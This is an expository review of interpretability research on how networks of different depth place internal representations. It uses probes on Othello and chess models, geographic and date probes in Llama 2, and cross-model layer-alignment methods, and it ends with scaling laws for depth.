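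In the pretrained language model OLMo-3-7B, activations for English and Polish translations are most similar in the middle layers, as in the synthetic networks. Cagnetta and Acevedo examined five other pretrained language models using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of separate features. Features in later layers generally stayed active for more tokens in a row, although this levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the network. We would expect this if later layers represented more abstract properties of the text, such as its topic. But these measurements compare layers within each model, not models of different depths.

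## Where do networks of different depth represent the state of a game or of the world?

In a board game, the rules determine the correct position after every move, so researchers can train networks of different depths on the same games and find the layers at which each one represents the board. In experiments with Othello, the board estimate stays at the same layer index in deeper networks, whereas in chess it moves to later layers and keeps the same relative depth. Evidence from language models is less direct because the larger models differ from the smaller ones in more than depth.

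### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares where players had placed discs, and it learned to predict the next square. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers trained it without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

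They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of their own, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The model seemed to represent the board in a form that a linear probe could not read.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly on Othello-GPT because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Othello-GPT instead represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one move later. A linear probe uses the same weights on every turn, so it cannot read the "mine" direction as black on one turn and white on the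 next. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, which shows that a probe with unsuitable labels can miss an estimate at every layer.

The model also uses this estimate. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the internal board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

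### Othello models with one to eight layers

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with between one and eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Their linear probes gave these results for the eight-layer model:

| After layer | Squares classified correctly | Average number of wrong squares out of 64 |
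|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 94.8% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 97.1% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 98.3% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 0.6 |
| 6 to 8 | 99.5% | 0.3 |

From layer 2 to layer 6, each layer removes between 41% and 47% of the remaining errors. We would expect this steady rate if every layer performed a similar refining step. Nanda and colleagues also found that probes trained on different layers point in similar directions, so the layers seem to improve one estimate. But as with next-token predictions, the average could improve smoothly even if the estimates for individual squares change abruptly.

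The three rules make different predictions for a shallower model. If the estimate kept its relative depth, layer 1 of a four-layer model would match layer 2 of the eight-layer model, at 94.8%. If it kept its distance from the output, the same layer would match layer 5, at 99.1%. Under both of these rules, the only layer of a one-layer model would match the last layer of the eight-layer model, at 99.5%.

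Hazineh and colleagues found similar first-layer accuracy in models with one, four and eight layers, which fits the idea that computations stay at the same layer number when depth changes. They report that the models were generally similar at any given layer. In this task, a deeper model seems to start the same way as a shallower one and then use its extra layers to correct more squares.

### Why the Othello result may not apply to deeper models

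Much of the first layer's accuracy comes from the easy part of the task. A square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after only the first attention step. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated that a classifier that knew who had placed each disc but ignored all flips would get 81% of squares right. The first layer of the eight-layer model, at 90.8%, therefore closes only about half the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. Models of any depth might do the easy part immediately and still differ in which layers work out the flips.

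The models may also have had too few layers to show stretching. The eight-layer model reaches its best accuracy at layer 6, so it has only two spare layers, and the one-layer and four-layer models have none. A network that is short of layers may need to do as much as possible in each one, which would make it resemble the beginning of a deeper network. Doshi and colleagues saw stretching in the synthetic grammars in networks with at least as many layers as the computation had steps.

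A 16-layer Othello model would be a better test. It should reach 99.5% probe accuracy at layer 6 if the layer index is fixed, at layer 12 if relative depth is fixed, and at layer 14 if distance from the output is fixed. The probes would need to be very precise, because accuracy is so close to 100% that small measurement errors could shift the estimated formation point by several layers.

### Where changing the board changes the move

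Hazineh and colleagues also tested which layers use the board estimate. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, and ran the model on the game with move B. At one layer, they changed the activations so that the probe would output the board after move A. If later layers use this estimate, the model's predictions should resemble those it makes after move A.

The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though probes decoded the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

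Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, offer a likely explanation. They looked for neurons whose activity follows short logical rules, such as being active when a certain diagonal makes a move legal. These neurons were most common in the sixth and seventh layers, and removing them from those layers most impaired the model's ability to choose legal moves. The first five layers seem mainly to compute the board state. An edit after the seventh layer therefore comes too late, because the model has already computed which moves are legal.

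The edits also failed in the one-layer model. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow models represent the board without using it to choose a move. But these edits came after the model's only layer, and edits after the last layer fail in the eight-layer model too. The one-layer model could still use a board estimate within its layer, between the attention step and the feed-forward step. A four-layer model with one attention head gave results similar to the eight-layer model's, so four layers are enough for an edit to the represented board to change the move.

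Karvonen found the same pattern by deleting a piece from the eight-layer chess model's internal board. With no edit, 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board missing that piece. Editing only the fifth layer raised the share to 85.5%, while editing only the eighth raised it only to 42.5%.

An edit at one layer may also be incomplete. Li and colleagues edited every layer from a chosen starting point onward, because later layers can recover the original board from activations that a single-layer edit does not reach. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly argues that several layers build and use the board together. Controlling the estimate therefore requires changes to several layers, even though reading one may be enough to find it.

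Late in the game, the model may not need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the model's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the one at which probes could read the whole board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal ones. The layer that matters for an estimate can therefore depend on the input, even within the same network.

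### A 16-layer chess model

Karvonen's two chess models have the same width and training data, but one has eight layers and the other 16. In the eight-layer model, the board probes were most accurate at layer 6. The 16-layer model first reached similar accuracy at layer 12. Both layers are three-quarters of the way through their networks, as the relative-depth rule predicts. If the estimate formed at a fixed layer, it would have appeared at layer 6 of the deeper model, and if it formed at a fixed distance from the output, it would have appeared at layer 14.

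Parts of Karvonen's paper number the layers from zero. If these layer numbers also start from zero, they refer to the seventh of eight layers and the 13th of 16, or 88% and 81% of the way through. The deeper model would still need almost twice as many layers to reach the same accuracy, so a fixed layer index would not describe both models.

The 16-layer model eventually represents the board more accurately than the eight-layer model (99.6% of squares compared with 99.1%), but this does not explain the delay. If it had formed the estimate just as early and then refined it, it would have matched the eight-layer model's accuracy at layer 6. The deeper model did not learn to work out the board as soon as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move, which Karvonen had expected to be most efficient. It still played better, winning 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess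 program Stockfish, compared with 46% for the eight-layer model.

The results from chess and Othello may be compatible. Hazineh and colleagues' main example is the first layer, where the estimate is still rough, and their models had few spare layers. Karvonen compared the layers at which the estimate was nearly complete, in a network that may have had more layers than it needed. But the tasks also differ in that the Othello model receives one token per move, while the chess model has to assemble each move from several characters.

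The chess models also estimate the players' skill, and probes recover this estimate best at the last layer of both models. This result is consistent with either a fixed relative depth or a fixed distance from the output.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

Language models' activations contain estimates of facts about the real world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models place names such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea" and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when news headlines were published.

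R² measures the probe's accuracy as the share of the variation in the true values that the probe explains. In every size of model, R² rose smoothly through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The three Llama 2 models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so their plateaus begin at around layers 16, 20 and 40.

The table expresses the Othello, chess and Llama 2 results in terms of all three rules.

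| Estimate | Layers in each model | Layer index | Relative depth | Layers left before the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board, rough version | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1 | 100%, 25%, 13% | 0, 3, 7 |
| Chess board, nearly complete | 8, 16 | 6, 12 | 75%, 75% | 2, 4 |
| Places and dates, start of plateau | 32, 40, 80 | about 16, 20, 40 | about 50% in each | about 16, 20, 40 |

The Llama 2 result fits relative depth much better than the other two rules. If the layer index stayed fixed, the 80-layer model would level off at around layer 16 instead of layer 40. However, these layer numbers come from a general description of the curves, not from an exact threshold for each model. The larger models are also wider as well as deeper. At 60% of the way through the layers, R² for places around the world was 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest, so the estimate improves only slightly with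 size.

Some of this accuracy comes from spelling. Garg predicted the locations of the same places from short strings of letters in their names, without a language model, and reached an R² of 0.61. A threshold of half the best R², or about 0.46, could therefore place the formation layer where the model has only processed the spelling. For places within New York City, spelling alone reached 0.33. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 0.22 and the largest 0.36, so these scores are weak evidence that either model has a map of the city.

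A probe may also supply some of the geography. If a model represented only which country each place is in, a probe could learn where each country is and produce a fairly good map. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. The probe's predictions for places in that country became worse but remained much better than chance. The model evidently represents more than each place's country, but the exact positions the probe predicts seem to depend partly on what the probe learned in training.

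### Concept depth

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) use the term "concept depth" for the idea that harder concepts become readable at later layers. They trained linear probes on nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families to classify examples from nine datasets. True and false statements about which country a city is in were among the easiest to classify, while questions that require several steps of reasoning needed later layers.

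Jin and colleagues report that accuracy usually plateaus at a smaller relative depth in the larger models of a family. This could happen even if the plateau began at the same layer number in each model. However, their printed formula for this "converging point" selects the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%. If accuracy stays flat until the end, the formula returns a layer near the end, no matter how early the plateau began.

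The accuracies themselves are easier to interpret. The table shows them for the statements about cities.

| Model | Total layers | A quarter of the way through | Halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 93.0% (layer 8) | 99.7% (layer 16) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 98.5% (layer 10) | 99.3% (layer 20) |
| Qwen 0.5B | 24 | 73.1% (layer 6) | 93.5% (layer 12) |
| Qwen 1.8B | 24 | 58.3% (layer 6) | 97.5% (layer 12) |

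If the smaller Llama model reaches 93% at layer 8, the larger one should reach 93% at layer 8 if the layer number is fixed, layer 10 if the fraction of total depth is fixed, or layer 16 if the distance from the output is fixed. The larger model is already at 98.5% at layer 10, which counts against a fixed distance from the output. Layers 8 and 10 are too close together for this result to distinguish between the other two rules.

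The two Qwen models show how much size can matter when depth stays the same. At layer 6, the smaller model is ahead by about 15 percentage points, but at layer 12 the larger one is ahead by 4. With a threshold of 70%, the estimate would appear earlier in the smaller model, but only the larger model passes 95% by the halfway point. If a 24-layer and a 40-layer model differed in this way, the difference could easily look like an effect of depth. The larger Qwen models do little to separate the effects of size and depth, partly because the paper gives the 7-billion-parameter model 32 layers in one table and 40 in another.

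One of the nine datasets requires tracking something closer to the state of a game. Each question describes several people who either flip a coin or leave it alone, then asks whether the coin is still heads up. Probes on Llama 2 7B were right 91.5% of the time at layer 16, while those on the 13B model were right only 82.5% of the time at layer 20. If the estimate formed at the same layer number in both models, the larger one should have been at least as accurate by layer 20. However, the dataset has only 500 questions, and the larger model may be worse at this task. Probe accuracy on the larger model also fell to 64.5% by the last layer, so a probe near the output would miss much of what the model had computed earlier.

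### Little new work changes depth alone

Little work from 2025 or 2026 repeats these measurements while changing only depth. Most newer Othello research uses the original eight-layer design. All the models in *MetaOthello* (2026) have eight layers, although some learn more than one version of the game. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) and *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also study eight-layer models.

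Some of this work shows that different properties of the board can appear at different depths. In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for features that identify stable discs, which no later move can flip. In their eight-layer model, these features were most common in layers 2 to 4, while the board probes kept getting more accurate in later layers. The features varied between two runs of the analysis, and the researchers warn that the features may represent simpler properties, such as being near a corner.

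Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, which suggests that the board estimate does not depend on one particular design. But the models differ in architecture as well as depth, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of depth.

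*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) tested probes at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 of a model that controls robots. Probes at the middle layers best predicted changes in the robot's surroundings. This resembles the pattern in Llama 2, but the experiment covers only one network depth.

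## Do the layers of small and large language models match?

Probes for a single variable, such as a game board or a city's location, miss most of what a model's activations contain. Researchers can also compare whole activation vectors between every layer of one model and every layer of another. In most of these comparisons, the layers match in the same order and at roughly the same relative depth, although early layers often match by layer index instead. However, two layers with similar vectors can still perform different computations.

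### Comparing vectors of different lengths

We can't compare two models' vectors number by number, because each model uses its own coordinates and often a different number of them. For example, each vector has 1,536 numbers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing relations between inputs. We give both models the same texts and, for each layer, subtract the average vector and make a table of the dot products between every pair of texts. With 100 texts, both tables have 100 rows and 100 columns, however long the vectors are. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

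CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here K and L are the tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

Another method compares nearest neighbours. We choose one layer from each model. For each text, we list the ten other texts with the most similar vectors at each of the two layers, then count how many appear on both lists. With 2,048 texts, two random lists would share about 0.5% of their entries.

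We can also fit a linear map, a matrix M that predicts one model's vector from the other's. The relative error is

‖h_large − M h_small‖ / ‖h_large‖

These measures can give quite different results. Suppose a layer of the small model represents only a text's language, while a layer of the large model represents the language in the same way and also represents the topic, with three times the variance of the language. CKA is then 1/√(1² + 3²), or 0.32. A map from the large model to the small one has no error, but a map in the other direction misses the topic and has a relative error of √(3/4), or 0.87. We need to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's to find out whether the larger model computes something new.

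### Vision networks and the block structure

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used CKA to compare residual networks that classify small images. The deep networks had between 32 and 164 layers, and the wide ones had fewer layers but longer vectors. When networks of different shapes had similar accuracy, their most similar layers were at broadly the same relative depth.

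The design of these networks may partly explain this result. Each has three stages, and the vector size changes between them. A deeper network has more layers in every stage, so these changes always come about one third and two thirds of the way through. Transformers have no such fixed points, so the result may not apply to them.

The largest networks also had what Nguyen and colleagues call a block structure, a long run of layers with nearly identical CKA patterns. Smaller networks had it too when they were trained on less data, so it seems to depend on a network's size relative to its training data. But the activations inside the blocks were dissimilar between networks, even those of the same design trained from different random starting points.

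A single direction caused the block. It accounted for most of the variance in these layers and passed through them almost unchanged. CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so the layers looked alike. When the researchers removed that direction, the block nearly disappeared.

Probes for the image's class improved little from layer to layer inside the block, and deleting parts of the middle stage hardly affected accuracy. In these networks, many of the added layers neither computed a new abstraction nor noticeably refined the answer.

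### A linear map for every pair of layers

Csordás and colleagues compared two language models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one. Training these maps, more than 1,300 of them, took 80 days of computing time on one graphics processor. Both models split text into the same tokens, so the researchers could compare their vectors position by position.

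A linear map can rescale and combine features, but it cannot perform most new computations. For example, if the smaller model represents "the speaker is joking" and "the speaker is angry" as two independent features that are each on or off, no linear map can compute exactly whether both are on. If the larger model used its extra layers for many such computations, some of its layers should be hard to predict linearly from any layer of the smaller model.

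Layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best, with the lowest error along a diagonal from the first layers of both models to the last. Layer 14 of the smaller model would therefore correspond to about layer 24 of the larger one. If layers matched by index, it would correspond to layer 14, and if they matched by distance from the output, to layer 34. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is probably a "stretched out" version of the smaller one, though they note testing only one pair of models.

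A diagonal is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may seem. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, and Csordás and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between these vectors was often close to 1 in Llama 3.1 70B. Both Qwen models begin with the current token and end with a prediction of the next one. Suppose that in each model, information about the current token fades steadily while information about the next one grows. The layers halfway through the two models would then match each other best, even if the models used different steps to make the prediction. The diagonal shows only that the activations change gradually and in the same order.

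A low error also does not necessarily mean that two layers share much information about the text, because the vectors at a given layer tend to point in similar directions whatever the text is. If the part common to all texts made up 90% of the vectors' squared length, a map that reproduced only that part would have a relative error of √0.1, or about 0.32. This would lower the error for all pairs of layers, so it does not explain the diagonal.

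A stricter test would compare what each layer adds, h(l+1) − h(l), instead of the accumulated vectors h(l). If the larger model were just a stretched version of the smaller one, the contribution of each layer in the smaller model should match that of one layer, or two neighbouring layers combined, in the larger model.

### Shared neighbours in 24 models

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares nearest neighbours in 24 models with 16 to 80 layers. It uses 2,048 web texts and records each model's vector at the last token.

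One of the texts was an article about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of its ten nearest neighbours, many of which ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had no neighbours in common. Evidently, the representation of a text changes with depth, and some of the changes are the same in both models.

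The Llama model has 32 layers and the Gemma model has 42, so the two layers in each pair in this example are the same distance from the output, with 22 layers remaining for the first pair and 2 for the second. Layer 10 is 31% of the way through the Llama model, while layer 20 is 48% of the way through the Gemma model. Across all the models, however, Wolfram and Schein found that the most similar layers were usually close to the same relative depth.

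They also tested whether the similarity of neighbouring layers could explain the diagonal. They cut each table of similarities into blocks of five by five layers and shuffled the blocks, which preserved the similarity between neighbours but destroyed the larger pattern. For every pair of models, the real table had a significantly stronger diagonal than the shuffled ones.

This test cannot show which of the three rules is correct, because it uses a wide band as the diagonal. For models with 32 and 42 layers, the band pairs layer 10 of the shallower model with layers 10 to 20 of the deeper one. That range includes the matching layer under all three rules, which is layer 10 for a fixed layer index, layer 13 for a fixed relative depth, and layer 20 for a fixed distance from the output.

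Matching layers also sit at different relative depths when two models differ greatly in size. The early layers of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, corresponded almost one to one with those of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80. Wolfram and Schein report that this generally holds for the first 15 to 20 layers, much as layers match by index in Othello models. If the first 15 layers match, the other 17 layers of the Mistral model must correspond to 65 layers of the Llama model. The researchers suggest that every model needs the early layers to parse its input, while a smaller model can do the more abstract work in the middle with fewer layers.

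The result also depends on the text used. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of characters, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled one another because they grouped strings by their last few characters.

*Semantic Convergence* (2025) found a similar mixture of rules in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have 26 and 42 layers. The researchers compared the features that sparse autoencoders found in each layer of the two models. The table shows some of the best-matching layers alongside the three predictions.

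| Layer in the 2B model | Matching layer in the 9B model | Same layer index | Same relative depth | Same distance from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| 14 | 19 | 14 | 23 | 30 |
| 22 | 39 | 22 | 36 | 38 |

The early layers match by index, and the late layer is closest to the fixed-distance prediction. This would make sense if both models used a similar number of layers to read the input and to prepare the output, with the larger model's extra layers mostly in the middle. But these are only a few examples, and the match for layer 14 comes from a different measure than the others. That exact match is uncertain because the measure peaked at 0.73 and was between 0.64 and 0.71 for nearby pairs of middle layers.

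### Learning which layers correspond

All these methods compare one layer with one other layer. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, allowed several layers of one model to correspond to a single layer of another. Their method, called MATCHA, predicts the activations of a target model from those of a source model in two steps:

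1. A layer map gives every source layer a weight for each target layer. To predict target layer 5, for example, it might add 0.2 times the vector from source layer 3, 0.5 times the one from layer 4, and 0.3 times the one from layer 5. The weights add up to 1 and can change with the prompt.
2. A feature map converts the combined vector into the target model's coordinates. It uses the same conversion for every layer.

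The researchers trained both maps together on about 1,000 prompts, using the vector at each prompt's last token. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 16 to 36 layers, and trained a map in each direction for every pair, 42 in total. The learned maps can also transfer a probe or a steering intervention from one model to another.

For comparison, two fixed rules replaced the learned layer map. The table shows how often the predicted vector was closer to its real target vector than to the target vector of any other test prompt.

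| Direction | Fixed distance from the output | Fixed relative depth | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between models of equal depth (6 pairs) | 71.6% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| From deeper to shallower (18 pairs) | 75.9% | 75.7% | 84.7% |
| From shallower to deeper (18 pairs) | Not applicable | 68.6% | 80.8% |

The learned map did best in every group, but most of its advantage seems to have little to do with depth. It was about 11 percentage points better even when the two models had the same number of layers, in which case both fixed rules pair each layer with the same-numbered layer. The two fixed rules nearly tied when the source was deeper, so we can't use this score to determine which of them is right. Relative depth did better (91.8% compared with 87.4%) on a related score, which starts from the real vector and looks for the closest prediction.

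The learned weights mostly linked layers at the same relative depth, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. When the models differed in depth, the pattern also curved near the middle. The pattern was less clear for maps to and from the Gemma model.

Sudakov and colleagues conclude that layers correspond many to many. To test this, they kept only the source layers with the largest weights for each target layer. Keeping one layer made the predictions much worse, and keeping several was still worse than using them all. However, they appear to have removed layers from maps already trained on all of them, so the feature map was fitted to a mixture of layers. A map trained from the start with one source layer per target layer would probably predict better than one cut down to a single layer after training.

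Some of the band may also come from the method. The feature map is the same for every layer, so a fixed rule gives the same basic prediction for any two target layers that share a source layer. Some target layers must share one when the target model is deeper. A learned map can avoid these repeated predictions by blending neighbouring source layers in different proportions.

The two smaller Qwen models show how much this could matter. From the 36-layer model to the 28-layer one, the learned map's prediction error was only 4% lower than the relative-depth rule's (0.0332 versus 0.0346). In the other direction, it was 27% lower (0.0373 versus 0.0510). A band of weights could therefore mean that a target layer lies between two source layers, not that it combines what several of them compute. But this cannot explain the learned map's gain between models of equal depth, where no two target layers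 have to share a source.

It is also unclear how much the correspondence depends on the prompt. Sudakov and colleagues found that maps with fixed weights did worse when trained from scratch. But when they averaged the weights of a trained prompt-dependent map and kept them fixed, the averaged map had the lowest error in 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the full method. In those 21 pairs, the same layers seem to correspond whatever the prompt. The averaged map did badly when Gemma 2 2B was the target, with 1.5 to 3.6 times the error of the full method.

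### Small variables that a whole-vector comparison can miss

Even a very accurate match between whole vectors could leave out the variable we care about. Suppose a statement's truth accounts for 1% of the variance at some layer of the larger model. If the smaller model matches everything else perfectly but has no information about truth, the linear map's relative error is about √0.01, or 0.1, and CKA is above 0.9999. A truth probe on the smaller model would still do no better than chance.

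Models agree much less on fine distinctions than on broad ones. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured the distances between texts in 16 models, mostly at the second-to-last layer, and compared how pairs of models ranked these distances. The correlation was about 0.53 over all the texts but only about 0.10 among each text's closest neighbours. Part of this drop may be statistical, because nearly equal distances are harder to rank. For sentences with the same grammatical form but different meanings, the correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for a more varied set.

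Model size can also inflate similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the idea that models become more alike as they grow. It found that wider vectors raise the raw scores of even unrelated representations, and that searching more layers for the best match raises scores too. After correction for both effects, the trend toward greater similarity largely disappeared for measures of overall structure, but models still agreed significantly on nearest neighbours. This is compatible with the low correlation that Wu and Khosla found, because two models can agree on which texts are close without ranking them in the same order.

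The location of a single variable can also differ greatly from the whole-vector pattern. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The best probe was at a relative depth of 0.96 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, or about layer 27 of 28, and at 0.021 in Qwen 2.5 14B, or about layer 1 of 48. Csordás and colleagues compared the same two model sizes, and their diagonal would have put the best probe in the 14B model near layer 46.

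However, the layer where a probe scores best can be a poor guide to where an estimate forms. If a probe scored 0.97 at layer 1 and 0.96 at layer 46, a small change in the data could move the peak across almost the entire network. A probe at layer 1 may also be detecting particular words that are common in test prompts.

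## Why does prediction error keep falling as layers are added?

Deeper language models usually predict text better, and how quickly they improve as layers are added is a clue to what the extra layers do. Researchers measure prediction error with the loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If that probability was 25%, the loss is 1.39 nats, and it falls to 0.69 nats at 50%.

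Liu and colleagues compared three accounts of how extra layers lower the average loss. They conclude that most layers in current language models make separate, noisy attempts at the same task, and that adding layers helps because their errors partly cancel.

### Three accounts of the extra layers

In the first account, called compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from earlier ones, so a deeper network has more levels of abstraction. In the second, procedural assembly, the residual stream follows a smooth path from input to output, and each layer takes one step along it. More layers mean shorter steps that follow the curve more closely, just as a polygon with more sides is closer to a circle. In the third, ensemble averaging, many layers approximate the same transformation and the residual stream adds up the results. Veit and colleagues had already described residual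 image classifiers as ensembles.

| | New levels of abstraction | Finer steps on a smooth path | Averaging noisy attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each update in a deeper network | Similar at matching early layers | Smaller, roughly 1/depth | Smaller, roughly 1/depth |
| Direction of successive updates | No general prediction | Similar | Nearly unrelated |
| Loss due to limited depth | Depends on the data | Roughly 1/depth³ after full training | Roughly 1/depth |

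The first account also predicts that the vectors for simple inputs should stop changing early, because they need fewer levels of abstraction.

### Small, even updates in Pythia

To test these predictions, Liu and colleagues ran about 2 million tokens of web text through the Pythia models and measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream vector, much as Gromov and colleagues did for groups of layers. In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned the vector by nearly 90 degrees, while most of the middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles. The researchers compared each token's sequence of angles with two artificial patterns, one in which every middle layer turns the vector by 26 degrees and one in which the turning stops early. About 99.6% of tokens fell into a group near the even pattern and 0.4% into a group near the early-stopping pattern.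 The tokens they checked in the smaller group were the first tokens of documents, not easy words in general.

In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector by a smaller angle, which was on average roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If the middle layers of a 24-layer model turn the vector by 26 degrees each, those of a 48-layer model would turn it by about 13. The first and last layers turned it by large angles at every depth, so they may perform functions that a network needs however deep it is. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, except that the last layer of the OPT models did not turn the vector much.

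These measurements are evidence against the first account as a description of most layers, although a layer that barely changes the vector's direction can still compute something important. The updates also vary in size across layers in some models. Csordás and colleagues found that their relative size drops sharply near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

The first two predictions for a smooth path and for averaging differ only in the direction of successive updates. On a smooth path with many short steps, each step should point in almost the same direction as the next. In Pythia, the angle between neighbouring updates was generally large, which fits averaging better. But Liu and colleagues did not know how large the angle would be in a trained network that followed a smooth path, which is one reason they also built a toy model.

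### Loss as a function of depth

Researchers usually describe loss as a function of the total number of parameters and the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues gave width and depth separate terms:

L = c₁/m^α + c₂/ℓ^β + c₃/D^γ + L₀

Here m is the model's width, ℓ its number of layers and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent β determines how quickly extra layers reduce the depth term. With β = 1, a depth term of 0.2 nats at 20 layers would fall to 0.1 at 40 layers and 0.05 at 80.

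They fitted this formula to 203 results from Chinchilla, a large set of language models that DeepMind trained to study the effects of size and data. They left out the 40 results with the highest loss, mostly from models with too little training. The fitted depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, and the formula's predictions were off by 0.4% on average. When they subtracted two from the number of layers, because the first and last layers behave differently, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

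An exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is compatible with both 1 and 1.5, but is six standard errors below the 3 that the smooth-path account predicts. When the researchers refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, the exponent averaged 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. Resampling should give roughly the same centre and spread as the original fit, so the much narrower spread is hard to trust.

Width and depth also tend to grow together in the Chinchilla models, so their effects are harder to separate. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fixed the depth exponent at 1 and found that the formula described Pythia and Chinchilla well. They consider the Pythia evidence weaker because those models cover a narrow range of sizes. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate the two terms. Liu and Gore also calculate that when developers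 divide computing power optimally, limited depth causes only a sixth of the loss that more resources could remove. Doubling the depth alone would then remove a twelfth of this reducible loss.

In some designs, adding layers eventually helps less or even hurts. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) reports tests of transformers with 8 to 128 layers, all with the same inner width and amount of training data. The ordinary design improved less between 64 and 128 layers than its earlier trend predicted. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), transformers with pre-norm, a common design that rescales each layer's input, stopped improving after 256 layers and did worse at 512. A modified design kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers, so the limit seems to come from the architecture rather than the task.

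### A teacher with a known path

In the toy model, a 128-layer residual network (the teacher) generates the correct answers, and networks with 6 to 48 layers (the students) learn to reproduce them. All the networks have the same width, so a student's remaining error after full training comes from its limited depth. The networks have no attention, and their inputs are random vectors.

Liu and colleagues used two kinds of teacher. In one, every layer has the same weights, so the teacher's vector follows a smooth path that a student can imitate in larger steps. In the other, each layer has its own random weights, so the vector moves more like a random walk and the student has no smooth path to follow.

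The expected loss for each case depends on how the layers' errors add up. If a student with ℓ layers follows a smooth path in steps of length 1/ℓ, each step has an error proportional to 1/ℓ². If these errors are unrelated, their total is about √ℓ times a single error, so it scales as 1/ℓ^1.5. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/ℓ³.

If each layer instead approximates the whole transformation, its error does not shrink as the network gets deeper, but its output makes up only 1/ℓ of the total. Unrelated errors then add up to √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

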